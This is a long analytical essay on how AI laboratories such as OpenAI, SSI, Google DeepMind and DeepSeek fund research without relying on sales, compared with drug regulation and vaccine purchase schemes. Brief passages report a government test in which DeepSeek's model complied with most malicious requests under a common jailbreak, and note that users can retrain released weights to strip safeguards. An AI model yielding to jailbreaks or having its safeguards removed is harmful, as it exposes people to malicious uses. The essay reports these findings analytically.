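The quarterly results support the lower number. A run rate of $50bn means sales of about $4.2bn in September, which leaves $2.9bn for each of July and August. A run rate of $70bn would mean $5.8bn in September and only $2.1bn in each of the two earlier months, so sales would have had to fall below the second quarter's monthly average and then almost triple.

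OpenAI also gave $70bn as a forecast, telling investors that its run rate had reached $50bn and would rise to $70bn by the end of 2026, according to Reuters reporting relayed by The Paypers (2026). Mistaking this forecast for the September figure would overstate OpenAI's sales by 40%.

Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that people took the gap as an admission that AI companies' business models were weaker than their leaders claimed. OpenAI's sales did not fall by $20bn, so the gap is not a good reason for doubt, though the losses are.

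### Why OpenAI postponed its listing

In June, OpenAI was already leaning towards a 2027 listing for commercial reasons. Altman refused to accept a valuation below $1tn, and advisers worried about volatile technology shares and the fall in SpaceX's share price after its listing, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026). Investors reacted to the delay, and shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest backers, fell 13% in a day.

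In August Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told staff that it would be a public company in 2027, though she did not rule out an earlier date. She said the $122bn raised in March gave it flexibility, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). On 11 September Altman ruled out going public in 2026, citing safety.

Safety was not the original reason OpenAI delayed its IPO, though it may have settled the date. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, calls the safety fears valid but wonders whether they are easier to talk about than present concerns. The shelving is unlikely to have influenced the date, since Altman had ruled out a 2026 IPO more than two weeks before OpenAI confirmed the model was shelved. By December the company expected to list in the first half of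 2027.

### Did investors penalise the decision?

OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock market, so the best evidence is the price it could get from private investors.

| Date in 2026 | Amount sought | Valuation before the new money |
|---|---|---|
| March | $122bn, raised in full | $730bn |
| September | $30bn or more | At least $1.4tn |
| 23 October | Up to $30bn | $1.25tn |
| November | Up to $20bn, of which about $11bn had arrived | $1.25tn |
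| 1 December | Up to $20bn, with the round still open | $1.25tn |

OpenAI's valuation fell by 11% within about a month of the shelving. Rai (2026), relaying the Financial Times in *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn*, gives several reasons for the fall, none of which involves GPT-6.1 Astra. Some investors thought $1.4tn was too much, technology shares were falling, and people doubted that spending on data centres would pay off. Other investors had already put a great deal into AI or wanted to see the price of Anthropic's shares first.

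OpenAI cut its funding target from $30bn to $20bn after lowering its valuation, and for partly different reasons. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* mentions concern that the US midterm elections in November could create new obstacles to building data centres, which may help explain the smaller target.

Anthropic is a useful comparison because it was also preparing to sell shares but had not just shelved a planned flagship. In early October prospective buyers valued it at up to $2tn. They cut this to $1.4tn-$1.5tn after seeing its finances, and to $1.2tn-$1.3tn after the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% on 5 November. Anthropic's valuation fell by at least 35% in all, about three times as much as OpenAI's. The comparison is rough, since the $2tn was buyers' highest valuation of Anthropic, while the $1.4tn was OpenAI's own asking price. Still,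 it gives no sign that investors penalised OpenAI for shelving its model.

Shares in other AI companies did fall on some news about OpenAI. Two funds that hold chip makers' shares lost between 2% and 3% on 8 October, when news of OpenAI's lower run rate came out, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Reportedly Trails Prior Expectations By $20B*. The report links the fall to doubts about demand for AI, not to the safety of OpenAI's models.

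Some investors may still have lowered their valuation of OpenAI because of the shelving without telling reporters, and others may have welcomed it because another incident like the attack on Hugging Face could be expensive. The delay probably cost OpenAI less than $2bn in sales, so a $150bn drop in valuation from the shelving alone would make sense only if investors expected many more models to fail in the same way.

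A lower valuation also does a company little harm when it sells only a small stake. To raise $20bn, OpenAI would have to sell about 1.4% of itself at a $1.4tn valuation and 1.6% at $1.25tn. Raising $10bn less would be a bigger problem, because OpenAI lost more than that in a single quarter.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI lowered both targets because investors were less interested than it had expected. OpenAI's round was still open on 1 December, although Anthropic's shares had closed 17% above their offer price on their first day of trading in November. The two companies' accounts may explain this difference, which can't be due only to the general fall in AI shares. In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $17bn and an operating loss of $567m, about a twentieth of OpenAI's loss.

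## Laboratories that do not live on sales

OpenAI was able to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because customers and investors kept paying for everything else. Three other laboratories have paid researchers for years while earning little from the public. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) spends investors' capital, Google DeepMind has relied mostly on its parent's profits, and DeepSeek began with money from a hedge fund. All three have since come under pressure to release products.

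### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, a month after leaving OpenAI. He told Bloomberg that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the company would do nothing else until it had built one. On its website, SSI promises to keep safety ahead of capabilities and describes its work as "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Hetzner (2024), in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*, noted that the founders had not made clear how they would pay the bills or earn investors a return.

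Investors paid anyway.

| Date | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1bn | $5bn |
| April 2025 | $2bn | $32bn |
| July 2026 | About $5bn, from Nvidia | Not disclosed |

The investment firm Greenoaks led SSI's 2025 funding round with $500m, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*. SSI had no revenue at the time (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup*).

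The last sum, $5bn, is less certain because NVIDIA (2026) called its investment "substantial" without giving a figure. Verdict attributes the figure to Bloomberg. Added to the earlier $3bn, it brings SSI's funding to $8bn. Singh gives the same total in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, citing The Economist. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports "more than $7 billion", which is compatible with that total.

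SSI has just over 50 employees, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*. If each were paid $1m a year in cash, the average for OpenAI's London staff, the first $3bn would cover their pay for nearly 60 years, though computing will use it up much faster. Nvidia says the deal will give SSI about ten times as much computing power, and Globes expects SSI to return Nvidia's investment by buying its chips. Google, another investor, has also supplied SSI with chips, so both companies can earn something from SSI even if it never has a customer.

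### What SSI's investors expect

In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever how SSI would make money. Sutskever replied that it was concentrating on research and that the answer would "reveal itself".

Investors don't have to wait for that answer if they can sell their shares to someone more hopeful. SSI's valuation rose more than sixfold between its first two rounds, so $10m invested in 2024 was worth around $60m on paper by the following spring. A larger company might also buy SSI for its researchers. According to i-SCOOP's *Safe superintelligence*, Meta tried this and failed, then hired Gross, SSI's chief executive at the time.

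*On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* jokes that a laboratory without a product is safe, because people will judge a laboratory that has one by its revenue. There is some truth in the joke. SSI has no sales to compare with Anthropic's, and a disappointing first product could lower SSI's valuation more than another year without one.

Abram Brown, an editor at The Information, wrote in June 2024 that he hoped SSI's backers would see their money as "a philanthropic donation, not an investment for economic gain". SSI's founders, he wrote, were insisting that "the lack of a plan is the plan". He did not object to rich people risking their own fortunes, but venture capital firms invest other people's money, including that of public pension funds, and those investors expect a company to have at least some plan for making a profit.

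The rise in SSI's valuation is evidence against Brown's view only if early investors can sell at the higher price. Until then, a pension fund has a large gain on paper but still no plan for profit. Following his advice would also have helped SSI keep its promise, because a donor has no shares to sell and less reason than an investor to ask for a product. Globes reports that some of SSI's investors are thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a launch.

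### Whether SSI planned a model for 2026

Sutskever had already become less firm about the promise. When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe". He said the plan might change because superintelligence could take a long time to build and because powerful AI could do a lot of good if people could use it. But eight months later, in a joint announcement with Nvidia, SSI described itself as having "one goal and one product".

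In early August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026). On 25 August Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI investor, wrote that he had just received access to the most important model of the year, but did not name its maker. Globes reported the next day that Baker expected the launch by early the following week.

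Baker's remark is good evidence of a plan, because an investor is likely to know about one. The evidence of a release is much weaker. The other hints came from people who didn't name the company or were passing on rumours, and investors gain from excitement about a launch. In October Singh still described SSI by its funding and single goal, and reported no launch.

SSI might not see even a release as a broken promise. Sutskever told Patel that he imagines a superintelligence as like a very bright 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. It would learn at work, and SSI would release it gradually. By that description, SSI could present quite a modest model as the first stage of the product it had promised.

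Experts quoted by Globes think SSI's model may be able to learn continually. Most models stop learning when their training ends, and forget a document once the conversation is over. SSI's model would apparently update its weights, the numbers that determine its answers, as it reads. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant, warned that continual learning could change the model's nature unexpectedly. Continual learning would also make safety tests less reliable, because a model that passed a test might later behave differently.

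#### Safety without customers

Sutskever's main argument for staying out of the market is that competition forces a company into difficult trade-offs. Patel objected that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. Sutskever partly agreed, saying he now placed more importance on releasing AI early and in stages because even most people who work on AI struggle to imagine how powerful it could become.

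A laboratory with no customers has less reason to rush, but it also learns less about how its models fail. SSI could make up for this with outside testers or published research. SiliconANGLE notes that SSI has released no notable models or papers, and in 2025 even its investors had seen little of its work. Nvidia later received what it called "rare access". No public evidence so far shows whether SSI's safety work is ahead of its capabilities or behind them.

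### Google DeepMind and its parent's money

Google bought DeepMind, a London research company, in 2014 for a reported £400m. DeepMind had hardly any outside customers, so other companies in Google's group, now called Alphabet, paid for its research. DeepMind's British accounts show how this worked before 2023.

| Year | Revenue, nearly all from Alphabet companies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | £103m | £470m loss |
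| 2019 | £266m | £477m loss |
| 2020 | £826m | £44m profit |
| 2021 | £1.26bn | £102m profit |

DeepMind borrowed from the Alphabet group to cover its losses, and in 2019 its parent wrote off £1.1bn of this debt. It became profitable the next year because Alphabet companies paid it three times as much for research. A laboratory's profit means little when its parent sets the price of its work, as Alphabet does for DeepMind and OpenAI does for its London office.

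This cross-subsidy paid for research that DeepMind gave away. Its AlphaFold program predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists had often spent months working out by experiment. DeepMind published the code in 2021 and later made around 200 million predictions free to use. Two of its scientists, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, drew salaries throughout the work and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

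#### The failed bid for independence

DeepMind's founders did not think a single company should control very powerful AI. For years after the sale to Google, they negotiated for more autonomy, and one idea was to adopt the kind of legal structure that non-profit groups use. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had failed.

DeepMind had little to bargain with. It depended on its parent, Alphabet, for both income and computers. Alphabet had no obvious reason to keep paying for a laboratory it could no longer direct. The founders could have left and looked for investors, but they would have needed to explain how those investors would make a profit.

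Alphabet's managers can cut DeepMind's budget at any time. Those managers answer to Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold just over half the shareholder votes. Outside shareholders can sell their shares, but they cannot outvote Page and Brin when the two agree. The founders can therefore protect research from impatient investors if they want to.

### How ChatGPT changed Google's plans

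Google had built a chatbot called LaMDA well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but had let only a limited number of outsiders try it. In December managers told staff that Google had more to lose than a start-up if a chatbot gave people false information. Less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google announced a chatbot called Bard. An advertisement showed Bard getting a fact about a space telescope wrong, and Alphabet's market value fell by about $100bn in a day.

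Google's caution had suited its business, because people who used a chatbot might see fewer search advertisements. Suppose Google makes $100bn a year in profit from search, and releasing a chatbot would raise its total profit to $105bn, a gain of $5bn. Now suppose a rival releases a chatbot first. Google's profit would fall to $70bn if it did nothing, but only to $90bn if it released its own. Releasing the chatbot is now worth $20bn to Google, four times as much as before, although the chatbot is no safer.

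A parent company's profits therefore protect a laboratory from the market only while nobody threatens those profits. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind, and put Hassabis in charge. That December the merged laboratory launched Gemini, a family of models for Google's own products and paying customers. It also became more secretive. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before publication, so that rivals could not benefit from them.

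Google DeepMind has published far more about safety than SSI has. Its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 sets out dangerous capabilities to test for and how the company plans to respond. But in March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available several weeks before it published a safety report on the model. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking an international commitment, and the company replied that it was keeping its commitments. The delay prevented outsiders from checking the tests before people started using the model, though it does not prove that the tests themselves were late.

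Researchers can also leave. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced his departure in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop with three other senior researchers. The company has 43 staff and has raised $1.2bn, according to UA.News' *Startup co-founded by Google’s former chief scientist raises $1.2 billion*. Alphabet invested, so it now helps pay some of the same people without being able to direct their work.

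### DeepSeek and the hedge fund

DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, China, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses computer models to trade shares. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the fund, set up DeepSeek in 2023. High-Flyer already had engineers and about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips, bought before the United States restricted their export to China. Liang said in a 2024 interview that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but access to chips was.

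The fund managed roughly $8bn in early 2025. If it charged common hedge-fund fees of 1% of investors' money each year and a fifth of their gains, a year with a 20% return would have brought in $400m before costs. That could pay for a small, efficient laboratory. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 used $5.6m of computing, though this leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying chips.

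Liang held nearly 90% of DeepSeek, so until 2026 he was the main person who could cut off its funding. He cared more about building artificial general intelligence than about early profits. DeepSeek earned revenue by charging software developers to use its models, but it kept its prices very low. V4 Pro, from April 2026, cost about a thirty-fifth as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 per unit of text it wrote, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*.

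#### Outside money in 2026

DeepSeek ended its policy of refusing outside capital in June 2026. It raised more than $7.4bn, about $3bn of it from Liang, at a valuation of over $50bn, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. The technology company Tencent and the battery maker CATL were among the largest outside investors.

Liang's terms were unusually strict. Most investors had to put their money into a partnership that he manages. They received no votes and cannot sell for five years. A Chinese state fund invested about $150m directly, kept its voting rights and is exempt from the five-year restriction. Outsiders provided roughly $4.4bn in total, which would have bought at most about 9% of the company.

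On these terms, most investors can do almost nothing to punish Liang for holding back a model or giving one away. Some have still pushed DeepSeek to find more ways to charge users, Mint reports, and the company is expanding its teams for AI agents, which could bring in revenue. Investors without votes have influence when the company wants more money, and DeepSeek wanted more within months. In October it was raising about $15bn at a valuation of around $75bn, according to Radar Digital's *DeepSeek reportedly raised US$ 15 billion with Tencent and CATL*, citing Reuters. The round was not yet formally complete.

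Company records in November listed the investors, who again used a partnership. They included the state-controlled telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The Chinese government therefore has some influence over DeepSeek's funding, in addition to its power to regulate the company. The government wants China to become self-sufficient in technology, and DeepSeek has helped Huawei and other Chinese chip makers run powerful models on their hardware.

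### Why DeepSeek gives its models away

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download a model and run it without paying DeepSeek. This makes it hard to fund research from sales. Suppose it costs $1 to generate a certain amount of text, and DeepSeek charges $3 to help pay for its research. Another company can download the same model and charge $1.20. DeepSeek then has to lower its price or lose customers, and either way it has little left for research. A laboratory can publish its best models regularly only if it has another source of money or sells something else alongside them.

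Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek lost little by publishing its methods, since keeping them secret would give it only a short lead and its real advantage was its team. Free models also attract researchers and outside developers. For a company with a wealthy owner, these benefits may well be worth more than the lost sales. DeepSeek's 2026 investors may disagree, but Liang told them before the first funding round that he would keep publishing.

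As with GPT-2, a developer that releases a model's weights cannot withdraw the copies people have already downloaded, or stop users from retraining them to remove the safeguards. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The center belongs to a government that sees DeepSeek as a rival, but small choices in the test's design cannot explain so wide a gap.

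DeepSeek depended less on sales than OpenAI or Anthropic, yet it released its models as free downloads, the form that is hardest to control. A laboratory that does not depend on customers has one less reason to release a model early, but its owner may have other reasons. A law that banned only sales would not apply to free downloads, so laboratories that obeyed it would lose customers to a competitor that charged nothing.

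### How far the money would go

OpenAI spent $19bn on research and development in 2025. The table shows how long each source of money could pay for research on that scale.

| Source of money | Amount | Time covered |
|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer's fees in a good year, as estimated above | $0.4bn | 8 days |
| SSI's funding since 2024 | $8bn | 5 months |
| DeepSeek's two rounds in 2026, if the second closes in full | $22.4bn | 14 months |
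| Alphabet's net profit in 2024 | $100bn | 5.3 years |

Sutskever told Patel that SSI is less far behind in real research than its funding suggests, because other laboratories use much of their computing to serve customers and devote much of their research effort to product features. He is partly right, but the $19bn already excludes the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's spending on computing for research and internal use is a closer comparison. At Anthropic's rate in the first half of 2026, SSI's $8bn would last about eight months.

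He also argued that researchers can prove a new idea without the largest computers. The researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, used no more than 64 chips for any one experiment. But Sutskever accepted that more computing helps in building the best possible system, and SSI's deal with Nvidia suggests that the company has reached that stage.

SSI can probably afford one serious attempt at a frontier model with its current money. If that attempt falls short, it will need new investors, who may want to see a product first. Other research-first laboratories are in a similar position. Singh reports that 29 of them have raised a total of $23bn over two years, and fewer than 35% have anything on sale. OpenAI's operating loss in the second quarter of 2026 alone was more than half of that $23bn, at $12.3bn including share-based pay, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI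 launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*.

DeepSeek's methods and Chinese wages let it do more with its money than the table suggests. Even so, its first round was only 6% of the $122bn that OpenAI raised in March. An analyst quoted in Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* said DeepSeek had no reason to match its American rivals' computing budgets, because export controls stop it from buying the best American chips. If it could buy them freely, Liang would probably need far more outside money, and investors might not accept such strict terms a third time.

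Alphabet is the only one of the three sources that could pay for frontier research year after year without selling the resulting models. Few other companies earn nearly as much. Alphabet's willingness to pay would depend on whether a limit on selling new models applied to every laboratory. If Google alone withheld new models, rivals' chatbots could reduce the search profits that fund its laboratory. That threat would grow more slowly if no laboratory could sell a new model, and Alphabet could keep paying its researchers for longer than a company that relies on investors.

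## Medicines, which may not be sold until tested

Drug companies may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it. The United States has required evidence of safety since 1938, after a liquid antibiotic killed more than 100 people. It has required evidence that drugs work since 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries. Investors still pay for drug research, and economists have measured how the amount they fund changes with expected sales.

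### Paying for research before approval

A company first tests a promising compound in the laboratory and on animals, then on people in clinical trials. Phase 1 is mainly a check for harm and usually involves a few dozen volunteers. Phase 2 tests the treatment on up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 often compares it with a placebo or an older treatment in thousands. Most candidates fail before approval. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) cites a typical gap of 10 to 15 years between research and approval. *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) cites estimates from the 2000s that one successful drug costs $800m to $1bn, including the cost of failures and of capital.

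A start-up with nothing to sell raises this money in stages, and investors decide after each trial whether to continue. Suppose a drug will be worth $2bn if the regulator approves it. With a 10% chance of approval, the project is worth at most $200m. If a good Phase 2 result raises the chance to 50%, the project is worth up to $1bn, and early investors can sell their shares at a large gain before any patient has bought the drug. Many start-ups sell the rights to a larger company at this point, in return for an upfront payment, further payments if later trials succeed, and a percentage of sales.

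Large drug companies pay for new research with income from the drugs they already sell. Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation* that current sales matter even to a project that will earn nothing for ten years, because outside money usually costs a company more than its own. Governments pay for much of the earlier science. Dubois and colleagues report that in 2004 the US National Institutes of Health spent $28.5bn on research, while members of the main American drug industry association spent about $40bn.

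Scientists draw salaries throughout, although a small company whose only drug fails a trial may dismiss most of them.

### Patents and exclusive rights

A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file when they discover a compound, so each year of testing uses up a year of protection. A 1984 law restores some of this time. Qualifying companies get half a year of extra protection for each year in clinical trials, up to five extra years, as long as no more than 14 years of protection remain after approval, according to *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015).

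The table applies this rule to two imaginary drugs.

| | Quick drug | Slow drug |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, counted from patent filing | 10 years | 18 years |
| Time in clinical trials | 6 years | 16 years |
| Patent left at approval | 10 years | 2 years |
| Extension | 3 years | 5 years |
| Protected sales | 13 years | 7 years |

The slow drug reaches patients eight years later and then has six fewer years to earn its costs back.

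American law also grants exclusive rights that start at approval, so a long wait for approval does not shorten them. While they last, the regulator generally will not approve a rival's copy. They last five years for a new active ingredient, 12 years for a biologic (a drug made from living cells) and seven years for an orphan drug (a drug for a rare disease). Rare diseases are mostly those that affect fewer than 200,000 people in the United States, too few to attract much research otherwise. Acemoglu and Linn cite a study that found a relative fall in deaths from rare diseases after the orphan drug law took effect.

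In *Policy Incentives for Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Kong and Zhao (2025) studied a law that roughly doubled the period of exclusive sales for certain antibiotics. They found more activity at several stages of development.

Exclusive rights cost the government little at first, but patients and insurers pay high prices for longer, and some patients go without the drug.

### How research responds to expected sales

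A company will spend more on research as long as the extra spending raises its expected profit by more than it costs. If another $10m would raise a drug's chance of success by one percentage point, the company should spend it when success is worth more than $1bn in today's money. A fall in expected sales makes some projects unprofitable. Economists measure the overall response as an elasticity, the percentage change in new drugs for each 1% change in revenue.

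The effect of market size on drug development is hard to measure because good drugs also create large markets, so researchers look for changes in demand that new drugs did not cause.

Acemoglu and Linn used the ageing of the American baby-boom generation to estimate how market size affects the number of new drugs. They worked out which age groups used each of 33 categories of drug, calculated how ageing should have changed the market for each category between 1970 and 2000, and compared these changes with the drugs that the US regulator approved. When the potential market grew by 1%, the number of drugs with new active ingredients rose by 4% to 6%. But actual sales also grew by about 4% for each 1% growth in the potential market, so a 1% rise in actual sales corresponded to only about 1% to 1.5% more of these drugs.

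Dubois and colleagues used worldwide sales data for 1997 to 2007. They isolated changes in demand using population, national income and deaths from the diseases that each class of drug treats. They found an elasticity of 0.23, which means that one more new drug requires about $2.5bn of extra revenue over the years. Much of that money goes to drugs that companies would have developed anyway.

Vaccines allow a more direct test, because government policy can suddenly change demand for them. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) studied three American policies: a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all babies against hepatitis B, free flu vaccination for older people from 1993, and a 1986 fund that protected makers of some childhood vaccines from lawsuits. It compared trials of vaccines for the six diseases affected with trials for other diseases. New trials for the six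 diseases rose about 2.5-fold, and each extra dollar of expected yearly revenue led to roughly six cents of extra investment.

Finkelstein found no effect on animal tests or patents, although her data on early research were weaker. Companies may have responded mainly by testing ideas they already had. For most of the diseases, she judged the extra research wasteful, because effective vaccines already existed and companies were competing for the same customers.

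#### What a 10% fall in revenue would cost

The table converts two of the estimates, taking 50 new drugs a year as a rough figure for American approvals.

| | Acemoglu and Linn | Dubois and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | 1 to 1.5 | 0.23 |
| Fall in new drugs | 10% to 15% | 2.3% |
| Out of 50 drugs a year | 5 to 7.5 | About 1 |

Part of the gap comes from the markets studied. Acemoglu and Linn looked at American sales, while Dubois and colleagues included countries where drugs earn less profit. The United States accounts for about 40% of the industry's revenue but, according to Filson and colleagues, 64% to 78% of its profits, so a dollar lost there probably matters more. Filson and colleagues convert the 0.23 into an American elasticity of 0.23 to 0.58, which looks too high for a fall in American sales alone. A 10% fall in those sales cuts worldwide revenue by only 4%, which would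 reduce the number of new drugs by 0.9% if every dollar counted equally.

Dubois and colleagues also had to estimate most of each drug's lifetime sales from 11 years of data, and errors in those estimates could have made the response look too small. Their drugs were more recent, and companies may have already found the ones that were easiest to discover. Studies that count clinical trials tend to find larger effects than studies that count approved drugs, since many of the extra trials fail.

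In a simulation by Abbott and Vernon, described by Filson and colleagues, a 20% cut in American prices would stop roughly 8% of new Phase 1 trials, but a 50% cut would stop about half. If prices fell to the cost of making the pills, profits and privately funded research would both disappear. An elasticity measured from small price changes therefore cannot predict the effect of a permanent ban on sales.

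Filson and colleagues conclude that a 10% fall in American revenue would reduce innovation by 2.5% to 15% in the long run. The initial reduction could be larger, because companies that cut research would later face fewer competitors and restart some projects.

### The cost of a longer wait

These studies measure the effect of lower sales, but an approval rule is more like a delay in sales, whose effect Budish, Roin and Williams measured.

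They studied cancer because the length of a trial depends largely on how long patients live. One trial of a drug for advanced prostate cancer followed patients for a median of about 13 months and took three years in all. A trial for early prostate cancer followed patients for nine years and took 18 years. A private company paid for the short trial, and the US government paid for the long one.

Budish and colleagues matched American trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival data for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Nearly 12,000 trials accepted patients whose cancer had spread, about 10% of whom live for five years. Only about 6,000 accepted patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom live that long, and 523 aimed to prevent cancer.

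Early cancers might simply be harder to study or less profitable to treat. Blood cancers provide a check on this, because the regulator has long accepted blood counts as evidence that a treatment works, so companies do not have to wait for survival results. Among blood cancers, longer survival was not associated with fewer trials. The economists use this difference from other cancers to estimate that each additional year before sale reduces research by 7% to 23%.

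They also estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost around 890,000 years of life because of long waits. They assume that treatment for other cancers would have improved as quickly as treatment for blood cancers if the waits had been as short.

Some of this loss would remain under any system, because even a government that cared only about patients would prefer quicker results. But for every ten-point rise in five-year survival, there were about 13% fewer private trials, compared with 9% fewer public ones. Budish and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from patents running out and how much from impatient companies. They suggest using quicker measures of success where these are reliable, funding slow research with public money, and starting a drug's protection when it goes on sale.

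### American price negotiation since 2022

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 let Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, negotiate the prices of some drugs that had been on sale for years. The first ten prices took effect in 2026. They would have cut net spending on those drugs by $6bn, or 22%, if they had applied in 2023, according to an official estimate in ISPOR's *The Inflation Reduction Act and Medicare Drug Pricing*.

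Drug companies may now have less reason to look for new uses of an approved drug, because fewer years of high prices remain to pay for the trial. *Do Early Signals Persist?* (2026), by the National Pharmaceutical Council, an industry body, found that companies had started fewer trials of approved drugs since the law passed, but that government-funded trials showed no such fall. The data cover trials that began between July 2014 and June 2025, according to Becaris Publishing. *The world is not aware of how healthcare innovation occurs*, an article by the investment bank Leerink, cites an earlier, preliminary figure from the same body that put the fall at more than 35%.

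The comparison with government trials strengthens this evidence, since a general slowdown in medical research should have affected those trials too. However, the industry has an interest in the result, and testing an old drug for another disease is not the same as developing a new drug.

Total research spending, however, reached a record in the six quarters after the law passed, according to a Bentley University study of 134 drug companies described in *ICYMI* (2025), a press release from the campaign group Patients For Affordable Drugs. This contradicts any claim that research collapsed. But spending might have grown even faster without the law, and much of it went to projects that companies had started earlier.

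The think tank FREOPP expects very little harm. Its *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Is Having a Minimal Impact on Pharma R&D* estimates that the first ten negotiated prices will save $18.6bn by 2033 and lead to 0.62 fewer new drugs worldwide, or one fewer for every $30bn saved. At the $2.5bn per drug that Dubois and colleagues found, losing $18.6bn in expected revenue would mean about seven fewer. The two estimates are not fully comparable, because FREOPP considered particular companies that could absorb the cuts, while Dubois and colleagues measured how research responds to revenue across the industry. Drugs take 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, so nobody will know for some time which estimate is closer.

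### A promise to buy pneumococcal vaccine

Higher prices and longer patents do little for diseases that mainly affect poor people. Pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, killed hundreds of thousands of young children a year in the 2000s, mostly in countries that could not afford the vaccine, which cost around $100 a dose in the United States.

An advance purchase commitment is a binding promise, made before a product exists, to buy it at a set price if it meets a stated standard. In 2007 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5bn to such a scheme for pneumococcal vaccine. Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, ran it with several partners from 2009.

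Each company that joined promised to supply a set number of doses a year for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. For the first part of its supply, it received another $3.50 a dose from the donors' fund. The scheme's target was 200 million doses a year, and each company's share of the fund matched its share of that target.

Pfizer and GSK each initially promised 30 million doses a year. This was 15% of the target, so each could receive 15% of the fund, or $225m. That would cover a top-up of $3.50 a dose on about 64 million of the 300 million doses each had promised over the decade. Each company would earn an average of $4.25 a dose, well below the American price but on a large and fairly predictable volume.

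By 2020 more than 150 million children had received the vaccine, which had saved an estimated 700,000 lives, according to the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder. The donors' fund comes to about $2,100 for each life saved, though Gavi and the countries themselves also paid the basic price.

People disagree about how many of those lives the commitment saved. Pfizer's predecessor had been selling an earlier pneumococcal vaccine since 2000, and GSK's was already in late trials when donors made their pledge. The aid group Médecins Sans Frontières argued that the scheme paid large companies extra for vaccines they had developed for rich countries. Its defenders reply that it was mainly meant to get companies to build enough factories. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who support such commitments, point out that pneumococcal vaccine coverage in poor countries caught up with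 the world average almost five years faster than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine, which had no similar scheme. This suggests that the commitment helped, but the two vaccines also differed in supply and cost.

Evidence that the commitment led to a new vaccine is weaker. The best candidate is the Serum Institute of India's cheaper vaccine, which passed the World Health Organization's checks in late 2019. But the Gates Foundation also helped fund its development, so the promise of sales was not the only incentive.

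Companies received no money under the promise until they delivered doses. Before then, they had to pay their scientists and build their factories, so a scheme like this makes up for missing customers, but companies still need investors.

*Pharmaceutical Regulation and Incentives for Innovation in an International Perspective* (Dubois, 2025) discusses the wider problem that countries can free-ride on research that others finance. Any government could have benefited from fewer infections without joining the six donors.

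### How far AI resembles medicine

A medicine is easy to copy once competitors know its chemical structure, so drug companies need patents. AI laboratories protect their models mainly by secrecy, which has no expiry date but does not stop a competitor from building an equally capable model. A drug may have 13 years of protected sales, whereas Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra on some programming tests within 11 weeks of Astra's release.

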